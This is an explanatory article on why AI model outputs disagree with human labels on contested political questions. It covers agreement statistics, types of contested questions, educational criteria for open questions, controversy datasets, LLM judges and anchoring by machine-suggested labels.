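# When AI models disagree with human labels on contested political questions

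## What does it mean for a model to disagree with a label?

Researchers who test AI language models on political and social questions usually compare the model's output with a label, which is an answer chosen before the test. The label may be a code that people assigned to a text, a survey result, or an expert's sample answer. A contested question is one on which large groups of informed people give opposing answers, so people also disagree about the label. A mismatch between the model's answer and the label can therefore have causes other than a bad model.

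Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a newspaper article about a rent-control bill leans left, right or centre. The model answers "left-leaning", but the annotators who labelled the dataset had chosen "centre". Now suppose the researcher asks the model directly whether the city should cap rents. The model answers "yes", but the label is "no".

A results table would show one error in each case, but the two labels are different kinds of claim. "Centre" is a claim about a text, and a landlord and a tenants' organiser can read the same article and agree that it favours neither of them. "No" is a claim about what the city should do, or what some group thinks it should do, and the landlord and the organiser are unlikely to agree on it however carefully they read. Evidence that a model reads political texts well is therefore not evidence that its own answers on rent control are acceptable,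 or vice versa.

The article case is common in research. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), for instance, compares models' codes for 12,000 political news articles with left, centre and right labels from AllSides, a US company that rates media bias.

### How people and machines make labels

A gold label is the answer that a test treats as correct. Researchers also call it the gold standard or "ground truth", which *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) defines as the labels that people assume to be correct. Dataset builders usually have several people label the same item and take the majority choice (Plank, 2022, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*), but some have another person settle disputes. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), two experts with postgraduate degrees in subjects such as political science scored each news article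 from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and an undergraduate adjudicated where they disagreed. The researchers then converted scores of 1 to 3 into "left", 3.5 to 4.5 into "neutral" and 5 to 7 into "right". A score of 3 instead of 4 therefore changes an article's label from neutral to left, and readers can't tell from the label alone whether the experts disagreed.

Annotators follow written rules called a codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, built theirs for a set of political science tasks from seven parts, including definitions of the topic and the categories, rules for classifying, and the exact wording of the labels. The wording of a definition can make one label cover quite different articles. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of people and models labelling news together, defines "Center" in its prompts as publications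 that either show no significant political bias or carry a balance of articles from left and right. An article with no discernible slant qualifies, and so, presumably, does one that gives equal space to a fierce left-wing argument and a fierce right-wing one. The definition also describes publications, although the labeller has to judge a single article.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so many datasets now contain silver labels, which come from a machine or another cheap method. People sometimes check a sample of them. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on public comments about proposed US regulations, a model supplied every label. One researcher, who could see the model's choices, reviewed a sample and upheld 97 of the 102 labels that could be decided. The term is also used outside politics. *BioDivergence* (2026), a dataset of contradictions between biomedical abstracts, used a small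 language model for its silver labels. Two rounds of labelling by that model matched on 70% of items, so a silver label can change when the same model labels the item again.

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option. If six of ten annotators call the rent-control article "centre" and four call it "left", the gold label is "centre" and the soft label is 0.6 centre, 0.4 left. The choice between them can reverse a verdict on a model. Say model A assigns a probability of 0.95 to "centre", while model B assigns 0.45 to "centre" and 0.55 to "left". Against the gold label A is right and B is wrong. One of the measures that Plank lists for soft labels is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

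$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose option $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide. Here it comes to about 0.56 for A and 0.05 for B, so the model that "got it wrong" is much the closer to the people.

Questions that call for a paragraph-long answer need a different sort of label, called a reference response. This is a full answer that someone wrote in advance to show what a good reply looks like. Comparing many thousands of replies with it by hand is impractical, so researchers often use an LLM grader, a large language model (LLM) that scores the output of another model. The grader can also work from a codebook. Either way, it is another labeller, and its scores may be wrong.

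Labels are used to train models as well as to test them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a vast body of existing writing. In post-training, its developers adjust it, largely using human judgements about which answers are better. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from those judgements to score answers, so that the main model can learn to produce answers that score well.

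### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, $A_o$, which is the share of items that two labellers labelled the same way. Suppose a model and an annotator each code the same 100 articles.

| | Annotator: centre | Annotator: left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: centre** | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| **Model: left** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 4 articles, so $A_o = 0.88$. That looks good until one notices how much agreement comes free when nearly everything is "centre". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

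$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller kept their own proportions of labels but assigned them at random. The model uses "centre" 88% of the time and the annotator 92%, so by chance they would both choose "centre" on 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.8096 of the articles and both choose "left" on 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.0096, for a total of about 0.819. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.819) / (1 − 0.819), or about 0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If the articles had been evenly split, with 44 in each agreeing cell and 6 in each of the others, the same raw agreement of 0.88 would have given a kappa of 0.76.

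Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

In the table, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.12. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200, of which 180 are "centre" and 20 are "left", would differ: 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is again about 0.34. The two coefficients can differ more than this, because kappa uses each labeller's own label frequencies and alpha uses the pooled frequencies. Alpha also works with any number of labellers and with missing labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, stress that it also allows for degrees of disagreement. A researcher can count left against right as a larger disagreement than left against centre, which suits political scales.

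Real data show the same pattern as the invented table. When Nakamura and colleagues coded 100 texts from each of fourteen political science studies, their average raw agreement was similar for texts about fiscal policy (0.880) and commercial issues (0.900), but alpha was 0.734 for fiscal policy and only 0.372 for commercial issues. Artstein and Poesio point out that if 95% of items belong to one category, two labellers would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so 90% agreement would be below chance.

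Raw agreement is still worth reporting, because a handful of items decides the corrected score when a category is rare. If the model had coded one more of the annotator's "left" articles as "left", raw agreement in the table would rise from 0.88 to 0.89 and kappa from 0.34 to 0.42. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a table with high raw agreement and a negative kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports the raw figure beside kappa and alpha. The customary bands for judging these scores ("fair", "moderate", "substantial") are not universally accepted, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*. A score is often better judged against the agreement between people on the same task. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users dispute a claim, an LLM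 grader and a human expert using the same codebook reached a kappa of 0.52 on one category, close to the 0.54 between two human experts.

These coefficients have two limits that matter especially for politics. First, they don't show the direction of disagreement. In the table, the model moves eight articles from "centre" to "left" and four the other way. If those two numbers were swapped, raw agreement, kappa and alpha would not change, but the model's tilt would reverse. Detecting this requires signed disagreement, a count of mismatches by political side. Second, the coefficients treat the labellers as equals, so they cannot show which of them is right. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) scores the same model outputs twice, once with the human majority as the truth and once, using alpha, with the model and humans as two raters of equal weight.

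### Four readings of a mismatch

Most evaluations take the human label as the truth and so count every mismatch against the model. Nakamura and colleagues object that such a comparison cannot tell apart three possibilities: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible interpretation. Their last possibility covers two situations that call for different remedies, and it helps to split them. That leaves four readings:

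1. The model errs.
2. The label errs.
3. Both are defensible answers to the same question.
4. The label and the model's output answer different questions.

In the newspaper case, the model makes an error if it mistakes a long quotation from a tenants' campaigner for the article's own view. A bare "yes" to rent control is harder to call an error, because someone must first specify what the answer should have matched. If the user asked for a named party's position and that party opposes rent control, "yes" is clearly wrong.

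Some labels are wrong because an annotator misclicked or misread the instructions. Other annotators usually outvote these errors, so they do little harm. A bias that annotators share is worse. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers of an event may hold the same prejudice and both be wrong, so agreement cannot ensure validity. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) use the term "annotator sample bias" for the political version, in which annotators agree because the pool they are drawn from lacks people who would have read the text differently. Researchers who rely on high agreement to rule out bad labels will then miss the bias.

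Careful people sometimes disagree even when they have the same instructions. An article might report the rent-control bill in neutral language but give the landlords' objections only in its last paragraph. One annotator might give more weight to the wording and another to the order, and the codebook doesn't specify which matters more. Van der Velden and colleagues call this valid disagreement. The same thing happens on the policy question itself when people accept the same forecasts about rents and housing supply but differ in how much weight they give to current and future tenants.

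When a model and a label answer different questions, both may be right, which makes this kind of disagreement easy to overlook. Van der Velden and colleagues showed respondents in the Netherlands and the United States sentences about political parties, such as one in which Democrats say that the tax system "should be implemented differently", and asked for the party's position. Under a strict linguistic definition, the right answer is "no stance", because the sentence gives no direction of change. Under a lenient definition, which lets readers use what they know about the party, a directional answer is correct. Many respondents read a stance into such sentences. Whether they made an error depends on whether the researcher wanted to know what the sentence states or what readers take from it.

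*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes the same split in medicine. Medical experts and lay workers labelled a sentence about a physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked the sentence as saying that one causes the other, because they knew this to be true. The lay workers marked no relation, because the sentence doesn't state one. The "no" on rent control may have arisen in a similar way. If it records what most survey respondents thought, it correctly answers a question about public opinion, but the model was asked about policy.

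One way to tell the last two readings apart is to write the question out in full and see whether the conflict remains. If it disappears, the parties were answering different questions. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a codebook writer can always add a rule that forces a single answer. Aroyo and Welty describe a rule that produced agreement on a reading hardly anyone would choose. The annotation guidelines told labellers to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the capital had to count as locating her in the capital.

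### From noise to human label variation

For most of the history of language technology, researchers regarded disagreement between annotators as noise, a sign of vague instructions or poor training. Aroyo and Welty challenged that view in 2015, arguing that "disagreement is not noise but signal". They had many people label each sentence and kept every answer. In their experiments, it took at least fifteen labellers per sentence before the spread of answers became stable. The labellers were unanimous on a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed on one saying that DDT was used against typhus-carrying insects while antibiotics were scarce, and their disagreement showed that the sentence only hints at a treatment. The answers also exposed careless workers, who consistently disagreed with the crowd without any group sharing their view.

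Their philosophical conclusion, that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and bound up with consensus, goes further than this evidence supports. If annotators disagree about whether a sentence says antibiotics treat typhus, that shows the sentence is vague, but it doesn't change the effect of antibiotics on typhus. One of their examples does apply to politics with little change. Annotators in the 1990s would have thought "hero" a valid label for Osama bin Laden, but after 2001 the label would have become "terrorist". They concluded that labels need to be renewed.

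In 2022, Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation", which she defined as plausible variation between annotators, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an uncertain annotator, a real difference of opinion or several correct options. Her definition excludes errors such as attention slips. She chose "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. "Variation" fits the newspaper article well, since a text can support two readings at once. It fits the rent-control question less well, because the city will either cap rents or not, and people on each side usually think the other side is mistaken.

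In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that datasets should preserve variation in labels as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model. If training on majority labels alone gave better scores everywhere, someone who valued variation only as a signal would have no reason to keep the minority's labels, but Xu and colleagues would still keep them. Theirs is a claim about what matters, so no experiment can settle it, and they concede that acting on it requires money and computation. They also accept that some decisions must be settled, and they point to a court that issues one binding ruling by majority and records the dissenting opinions. How a chatbot should treat dissent when it answers a user is a separate question.

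Their factual premise is easier to check. They cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two human preference datasets used in post-training. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Yet most large preference datasets keep only one label per example. Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and report that the field still tends to remove disagreement by voting, and that people increasingly check machine-made labels instead of writing their own. Researchers need each annotator's choices to tell a mistake from a considered minority view, so Plank urged them to publish those choices, if only for a small part of each dataset. HelpSteer2's makers first released only the mean of five annotators' scores but have since released the individual scores.

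## Which contested questions have a right answer?

A question can have a right answer even when annotators or voters disagree about it, because millions of people can be wrong about a fact. People can also agree on every fact and still want different laws. Contested questions fall into four kinds, and a label means something different for each. Immigration raises questions of all four kinds.

| Kind of question | Example | Is a single gold label justified? |
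|---|---|---|
| Factual, with strong evidence, but still politically disputed | Are immigrants in the United States more likely to be in prison than people born there? | Yes: "no" |
| Factual, with unsettled evidence | Does immigration lower the wages of native-born workers who did not finish high school? | Only the label "unsettled", with a date |
| Value | Should a country admit more refugees if that costs its taxpayers money? | Usually not, except to record what a named group thinks |
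| Disputed concept | Is it fair to select immigrants with a points system that rewards education? | Only under a definition that the codebook states |

US census data have shown for decades that immigrants are less likely to be in prison than people born in the US. But many Americans believe that immigration raises crime, so a model that gives the correct answer about imprisonment rates may disagree with a large part of a representative annotator pool. Training on labels for settled facts can still have political effects. Researchers have found a political lean even in reward models trained only on true and false statements.

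Whether immigration lowers wages is a harder question. About 125,000 Cubans left for the United States in 1980, and many settled in Miami. The economist David Card found almost no effect on wages there. Decades later George Borjas reanalysed the data and found a steep fall in wages for men without a high-school diploma. Other economists replied that much of this fall came from a change in who was in the survey sample. A gold label of "yes" or "no" would be a guess. The label "unsettled" would be a factual claim about the research, and a model that sounded too sure in either direction would be wrong.

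The cost is given in the refugee question, so no study of the cost can answer it. As with rent control, people still have to weigh competing considerations, here the refugees' safety against what a government owes its own taxpayers. Most policy questions mix facts and values. "Should the United States admit more immigrants?" depends partly on wages and partly on whose interests count, and a researcher has to separate those parts before labeling it.

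Researchers can turn a question about values into a factual one by asking who holds a view. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, took 38 claims on controversial topics from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool for which parties state whether they agree with each claim. People disagree about whether EU countries should have permanent border controls between them, but the far-right party AfD is on record as favouring them. When the researchers asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to such controls, Meta's Llama 3 answered that there were signs many had been angry about it. That answer is wrong whatever one thinks of border controls, because it accepts the false premise that the AfD opposed them.

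People may agree about everything the points system does and still disagree about whether it is fair. Its supporters call it fair because the same rules apply to every applicant, while its critics object that people from places with poor schools can't earn the points. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie named ideas like fairness "essentially contested concepts", and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept expresses approval and has several parts that people can rank differently. For democracy, these include majority rule, equality among citizens and active participation. Each side knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use with arguments. Gallie thought no general principle could settle which use was best.

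"Racism" expresses condemnation, so it doesn't fit Gallie's account exactly, but disputes over it have much the same structure. One person reserves the word for hostility towards a race, while another applies it to any rule that leaves one race worse off. Codebook writers can choose one of these definitions. Researchers can then use the gold labels to check whether a model applied that definition, but not whether the definition was a good choice.

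### When should a teacher treat a question as open?

Teachers also have to decide which contested questions have a right answer. Philosophers of education distinguish directive teaching, in which the teacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, in which the teacher explains the arguments and lets pupils decide. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, suggests that debates about this distinction could become debates about which exam answers a teacher may mark as wrong. Gold labels determine which of a model's answers are marked as wrong, so the criteria philosophers have proposed for classrooms are also useful for testing models.

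The simplest criterion is the behavioural one, which Charles Bailey proposed in 1971. It counts an issue as controversial if a number of people in fact disagree about it. The main objection is that it counts too many issues as controversial. In 2014, teachers in California asked 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had happened. Bertucio (2016) points out in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* that Bailey's criterion would permit this assignment, since Holocaust deniers exist.

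In 1981, Robert Dearden proposed an alternative, the epistemic criterion. Under it, an issue is controversial only if "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to reason", so public dispute alone doesn't make a question open. By "reason" Dearden meant the knowledge and standards of evidence that people have developed by a given time. Questions can therefore close as knowledge grows, as many questions about the far side of the moon have.

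The criterion's best-known defender, Michael Hand, applies it to values as well as facts. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), he sorts moral standards by the strength of the arguments for them. He regards "keep your promises" and "do not cheat" as justified and would teach them directively. He regards "do not eat meat" and "vote in democratic elections" as controversial, because the arguments on each side are inconclusive. In his most provocative case, a 2007 article, Hand examined three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong, found none of them rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable, according to *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a student guide to the article. Few test builders would hesitate to label "Was slavery wrong?" with a yes, and if Hand is right, some value questions that divide large groups of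 people also have a right answer. This is why the table's entry for value questions is "usually not".

Two other views besides Bailey's compete with Hand's. Under the political criterion, a moral question is open when the state's public values, such as basic rights and liberties, give no grounds for commending or condemning the conduct. Hand accepts this as a limit on what the state may force people to do, but not as a guide to teaching. For example, the state shouldn't force anyone to eat well, but schools may reasonably encourage it. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy prefer a "politically authentic" criterion, under which pupils practise the debates that will have consequences in public life, even if some of the positions are irrational. A test based on their criterion could check whether a model explains a live debate accurately, but it couldn't show which side was right.

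Hand gives two arguments for the epistemic criterion. The first is that if teachers stay neutral on everything people dispute, pupils will learn that consensus, rather than evidence, justifies a belief. The second is that a teacher who persuades pupils of something the evidence leaves open must have used something other than reasons, which is indoctrination. Tillson thinks both arguments fail, because pupils may take a teacher's silence as an invitation to work out the answer, as Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith had pointed out, and because good but inconclusive reasons can persuade someone rationally.

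Tillson's own defence is narrower and depends on how much is at stake. If only doctors knew that smoking causes cancer, a doctor who mentioned it to a heavy smoker only after diagnosing the disease would have been wrong to keep quiet until then. On matters this important, Tillson argues, teachers should teach what is known. Since they can't check most of the evidence themselves, they should determine what is known by looking for consensus among the relevant experts. Dataset builders are in the same position, and for factual questions his test is probably the most practical one available.

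Warnick and Smith propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher states a view, gives the reasons for it and invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong. A written reference response can represent an answer like that, unlike a yes-or-no label.

### Who decides which views are reasonable?

The epistemic criterion requires someone to judge which views are contrary to reason. David Archard objected that sincere, conscientious people may disagree endlessly about whether a reason is good. Hand replied that conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including which moral reasons are good. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with public arguments over abortion, euthanasia and torture, in which people disagree about the quality of each other's reasons. Bertucio argues that without shared standards, the epistemic criterion reduces to the behavioural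 one, and the majority of educators, or the loudest, decide which questions are open.

Dearden granted that serious people may disagree over whether a matter is controversial, and he wondered what kind of expertise an expert on that question would have. Xin (2026), in *not up for debate?*, describes a current dispute over whether trans women are women. One campaigner for trans rights considers the question settled and compares opponents to believers in a flat Earth, while the academics Judith Suissa and Alice Sullivan argue that nobody has settled what a woman is. Two people can also agree on the answer and disagree about whether the question is open. Hess calls questions like this "tipping issues" because they move back and forth between open and closed. This one is also hard to place in the table, since some participants argue about biology, some about rights and some about the meaning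 of a word.

Other critics of Hand worry about mistakes. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) warns that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one. *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry* (2020) doubts that philosophers have decisive arguments even for familiar rules, and notes that keeping a promise becomes controversial when doing so would cause great harm. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand maintains that some moral standards are uncontroversial and that sorting them from the controversial ones does not ask too much of teachers. He defended his criterion again in *Revisited* (2026).

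Hand's best reply is that refusing to sort questions can also mislead. A teacher who presents a well-justified standard as though reasonable people disagreed about it misrepresents the facts, which Hand regards as tantamount to deception. This is a good argument against labelling everything "contested", but it doesn't help a test builder decide which questions to treat as settled. On the imprisonment question, a critic can check the builder's label against public records. Critics have no comparable check for many moral and religious questions, on which the philosopher John Rawls expected reasonable people in a free society to go on disagreeing. A builder who treats one of those as settled is relying on an argument that some annotators will reject, and readers need to see that argument to judge the label.

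### How datasets identify controversy

Dataset builders often ask annotators how controversial a question seems. *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023) did this with questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. The researchers labelled questions instead of topics because a controversial topic can include uncontroversial questions. More than 90% of the Quora questions were uncontroversial, so they first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score 483,007 of them from 1 to 5 for controversy. They then selected about a third of the questions that scored 4 or 5 and under 2% of the others, for a total of 29,201. They assigned each question to five annotators, who didn't see the model's score and could skip questions.

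The annotators rated how likely each question was to provoke a strong emotional reaction in the general public, and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. The researchers illustrate the four combinations with these questions:

| | Opposing opinions likely | Opposing opinions unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong emotion** | Does God exist? | Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason? |
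| **Weak emotion** | What breed of dogs are most cheerful? | Is the Earth flat? |

A question counted as highly controversial if its average rating was at least 4.0 on both scales, and 2,281 questions (7.8%) met that threshold. The percentage is high because the researchers oversampled likely candidates. Weighting each score group by its size in the original collection lowers it to about 2.7%. GPT-3.5's scores would have been a poor substitute for the human ratings, since only 12% of the questions it scored 5 met the threshold when people rated them.

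Individual annotators often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.35 on each scale), but their averages were more consistent. When two questions had the same meaning, their average emotion ratings differed by less than one point in 85% of cases. All the annotators were native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe, and they were asked about the public in the "Western world". Their ratings are therefore one group's guesses about how a much larger group would react.

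Those guesses are about how heated a question is and how widely opinions on it vary, and they leave out the state of the evidence. "Is the Earth flat?" gets a low rating because hardly anyone thinks it is. If a third of the public came to believe it, its rating would rise towards that of "Does God exist?" although the evidence hadn't changed. "Do vaccinations cause autism?" would probably get high ratings already, even though Tillson uses it as an example of a question that experts no longer regard as open.

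The opposite error is also possible. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's summary, Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and the public from disputes only among experts, which lack the emotional investment and the public stakes. An argument among economists about how to correct a survey sample would get a low rating for emotion even if the question was unsettled. Having people who know the research rate the evidence separately would catch both errors.

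The omission affects how models score. Sun and colleagues suggest that a good answer to a controversial question should acknowledge the controversy and cover the opposing views. An LLM grader rated 99% of GPT-4's answers comprehensive in this sense, compared with 17% for Dolly, a small open model. Covering both sides makes sense for "Does God exist?", but on whether vaccines cause autism, a model could gain marks for presenting a discredited claim as one of two respectable views and lose them for reporting the evidence plainly. The researchers suggest giving every controversy label an expiry date, which would help when public opinion changes but wouldn't solve this problem.

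### Balanced answers and one-sided judgements

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, relied on how people had actually answered, where they had the data. Their benchmark combines ten datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects from moral dilemmas to personal tastes. If a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of annotators had chosen the same one. The measure of spread behind this rule is entropy,

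$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who chose the first answer. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70–30 split still has 0.88 bits.

The political questions had no such filter. They came from ProCon.org, a website that sets out the arguments on each side of public debates, and from a dataset of questions on which web pages conflict. The researchers accepted them as questions without consensus because of these sources. One is whether DACA and the DREAM Act, a programme and a bill to protect people who came to the United States illegally as children, are good for America. Another is whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about including the Adam and Eve question.

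They tested five models, which newer ones have since replaced, in several roles. As an answerer, the model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read two short answers that another copy of itself had written, one for each side, and either chose the better one or declared a tie. In a variant, it scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and equal scores counted as neutral. In the debate role, two copies argued for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. On the 100 ProCon questions, Radharapu and colleagues report these percentages of neutral results:

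| Model | Answering | Judging a pair | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90 | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 18 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | under 1 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | under 1 | 26 | 64 |
| Mistral 7B | 99 | 13 | 30 | 38 |

Part of the gap probably comes from the different tasks given to the answerer and the judge. The answerer could choose "debatable", and when the researchers left a neutral option out of a preliminary test, GPT-4o often picked a side. The judge could declare a tie, but its instructions told it to compare the answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. One essay on DACA can be better than another even if the question has no settled answer. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the stance. The scoring variant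 also counts a model as having "taken a side" if it gives one essay 8 and the other 7, and the two scores differed by only 1.13 points on average.

The judges also seemed to favour particular positions. On citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, they relied on constitutional precedent. On scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections, they tended to default to "no". A judge's results barely changed when different models did the debating, which the researchers take as evidence of an inherent stance. But the results they compare are rates of ties, which measure how often a judge declares a winner and not whether it keeps choosing the same side. Counting how often each side wins when the essays are of equal quality would be a better test.

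Radharapu and colleagues suspect that training for balanced answers creates only "a facade of neutrality", which disappears once the model stops answering users and starts judging. They didn't test this. They also caution that a neutral answer isn't always appropriate when people disagree. Countries differ on whether drinking alcohol is legal, for example, and a developer may want a definite answer in each.

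GPT-4o called 94% of the ProCon questions debatable when it answered them, but as a judge of paired answers it would still have labelled one side as better about 80% of the time. Whatever its cause, this gap matters because developers use LLM judges to produce preference labels for training other models.

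## What does it show when annotators approve a machine-made label?

Researchers who let a model write labels usually have people check a sample, then report the share those people approved. An approval rate of 90%, for example, depends on the labels, but also on what the annotators saw, which labels they checked and who they were.

### How a silver label is made

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) used models to label 97,696 posts about the 2024 US election from the social network X. They report that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled 1,000 posts for 9 cents, and estimate that a single crowdworker would have cost $130.

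They began with a prompt that defined five categories (conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire) and asked for "true" or "false" on each. The prompt serves as a codebook, so its wording settles many disputes before labelling starts. For instance, "speculation" covers unverified claims that are driven by partisan interests and amplified in echo chambers, so a labeller has to guess the motive and the later spread from the text of one post.

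Six models then labelled every post. To check the models' labels, Wang and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,000 posts, about 1% of the total, and had three crowdworkers label each using the same definitions.

Researchers must then decide what level of agreement is good enough. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of programmers who work with AI, decides this separately for each thing it labels. It keeps machine labels where they match human labels well enough and has people label the rest. Wang and colleagues instead chose, for each category, the models whose majority vote best matched the crowdworkers' labels. They then released the dataset, in which about 60% of posts carry at least one of the five labels. Crowdworkers had checked the labels on 1% of the posts.

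### Seeing the answer first

Wang's crowdworkers labelled posts blind, without seeing a suggested label. In many other projects, including DOCKET, a reviewer sees the machine's label and accepts or corrects it. The reviewer only has to decide whether that label is acceptable, which is easier than working out which label fits. On a contested item, several labels might be acceptable, so a reviewer might approve a label they would not have chosen themselves.

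Seeing a label also changes what people think, because a first suggestion pulls their judgment towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it with 410 annotators, mostly on 200 passages from group conversations in New York about Covid vaccines and community needs. For each passage, five people marked which of 20 themes applied, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

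Crowds who hadn't seen GPT-4's suggested themes chose 40% of them, while crowds who had seen them chose 81% to 87%. The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the crowds' labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the reference set) with recall (the share of the reference labels that the model found). The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of the crowd that hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against those of a crowd that had. The number of passages labeled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19, which would give a health department a very different idea of why people got vaccinated.

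GPT-4's suggested labels didn't save any time, but they made most groups of annotators more confident. They also increased agreement. All five annotators chose 8% of the suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them. Much of the extra agreement came from all five seeing the same suggestions.

Some of this shift may have been improvement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual project that labels what a remark reveals about its speaker, had annotators work through more than 10,000 items. The labels they gave were nearly always right, but for many labels they missed about half the cases. A model caught some of the missed cases, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!", whose speaker is probably vegetarian. Schroeder's annotators may likewise have noticed themes they would otherwise have overlooked. One test would be to grade GPT-4 against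 labels from annotators who had seen a different model's suggestions. If suggestions mainly help people notice what is there, GPT-4 should do well against those labels too.

There is also some evidence that anchoring can be weak. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotion labels for Polish texts, two annotators first corrected machine labels on 40 texts and later labelled without seeing the machine's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the machine labels. This comparison is too small to outweigh Schroeder's experiment, but the extra time is a real drawback of labelling blind.

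*WhoSaidIt* has annotators commit to an answer before they see the model's. This is a sensible compromise because it keeps the blind judgement and still lets people correct an oversight. Where the label is visible from the start, researchers can at least check whether annotators accept more suggestions as they work, a test that *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) describes. The annotators in *The LLM Effect* (2024) questioned the model's labels at first and grew more comfortable with them over time.

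### What a 90% acceptance rate can hide

Suppose a model labels news articles as left, right or centre, and annotators review a random sample of 200 labels and accept 180. Twenty of the 200 articles are about contested questions.

| Articles | Checked | Accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Other | 180 | 168 | 93% | 89–96% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85–93% |

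The 90% is correct and useful to someone who wants labels for the whole collection. For the contested articles, the sample is consistent with an acceptance rate anywhere from below half to nearly 80%. The overall rate could hardly have revealed a problem with those articles, because it would still have been 84% if the annotators had rejected all 20 contested labels. Estimating the contested rate to within 10 points either way takes about 90 contested articles. A random sample would need roughly 900 articles to include that many, so deliberately selecting contested articles is much less work.

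*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to sort answers to political questions into left, neutral and right, and compared 180 of its labels with those of a person who knew American politics. The overall F1 was 0.83. It was 0.92 for left and 0.85 for right, but only 0.42 for neutral, a label the person had given to just 24 answers. GPT-4 was good at telling left from right, which was what the study mostly needed. A researcher who used it to measure how often a chatbot stays neutral would be relying on the category where it matched the person's labels least well.

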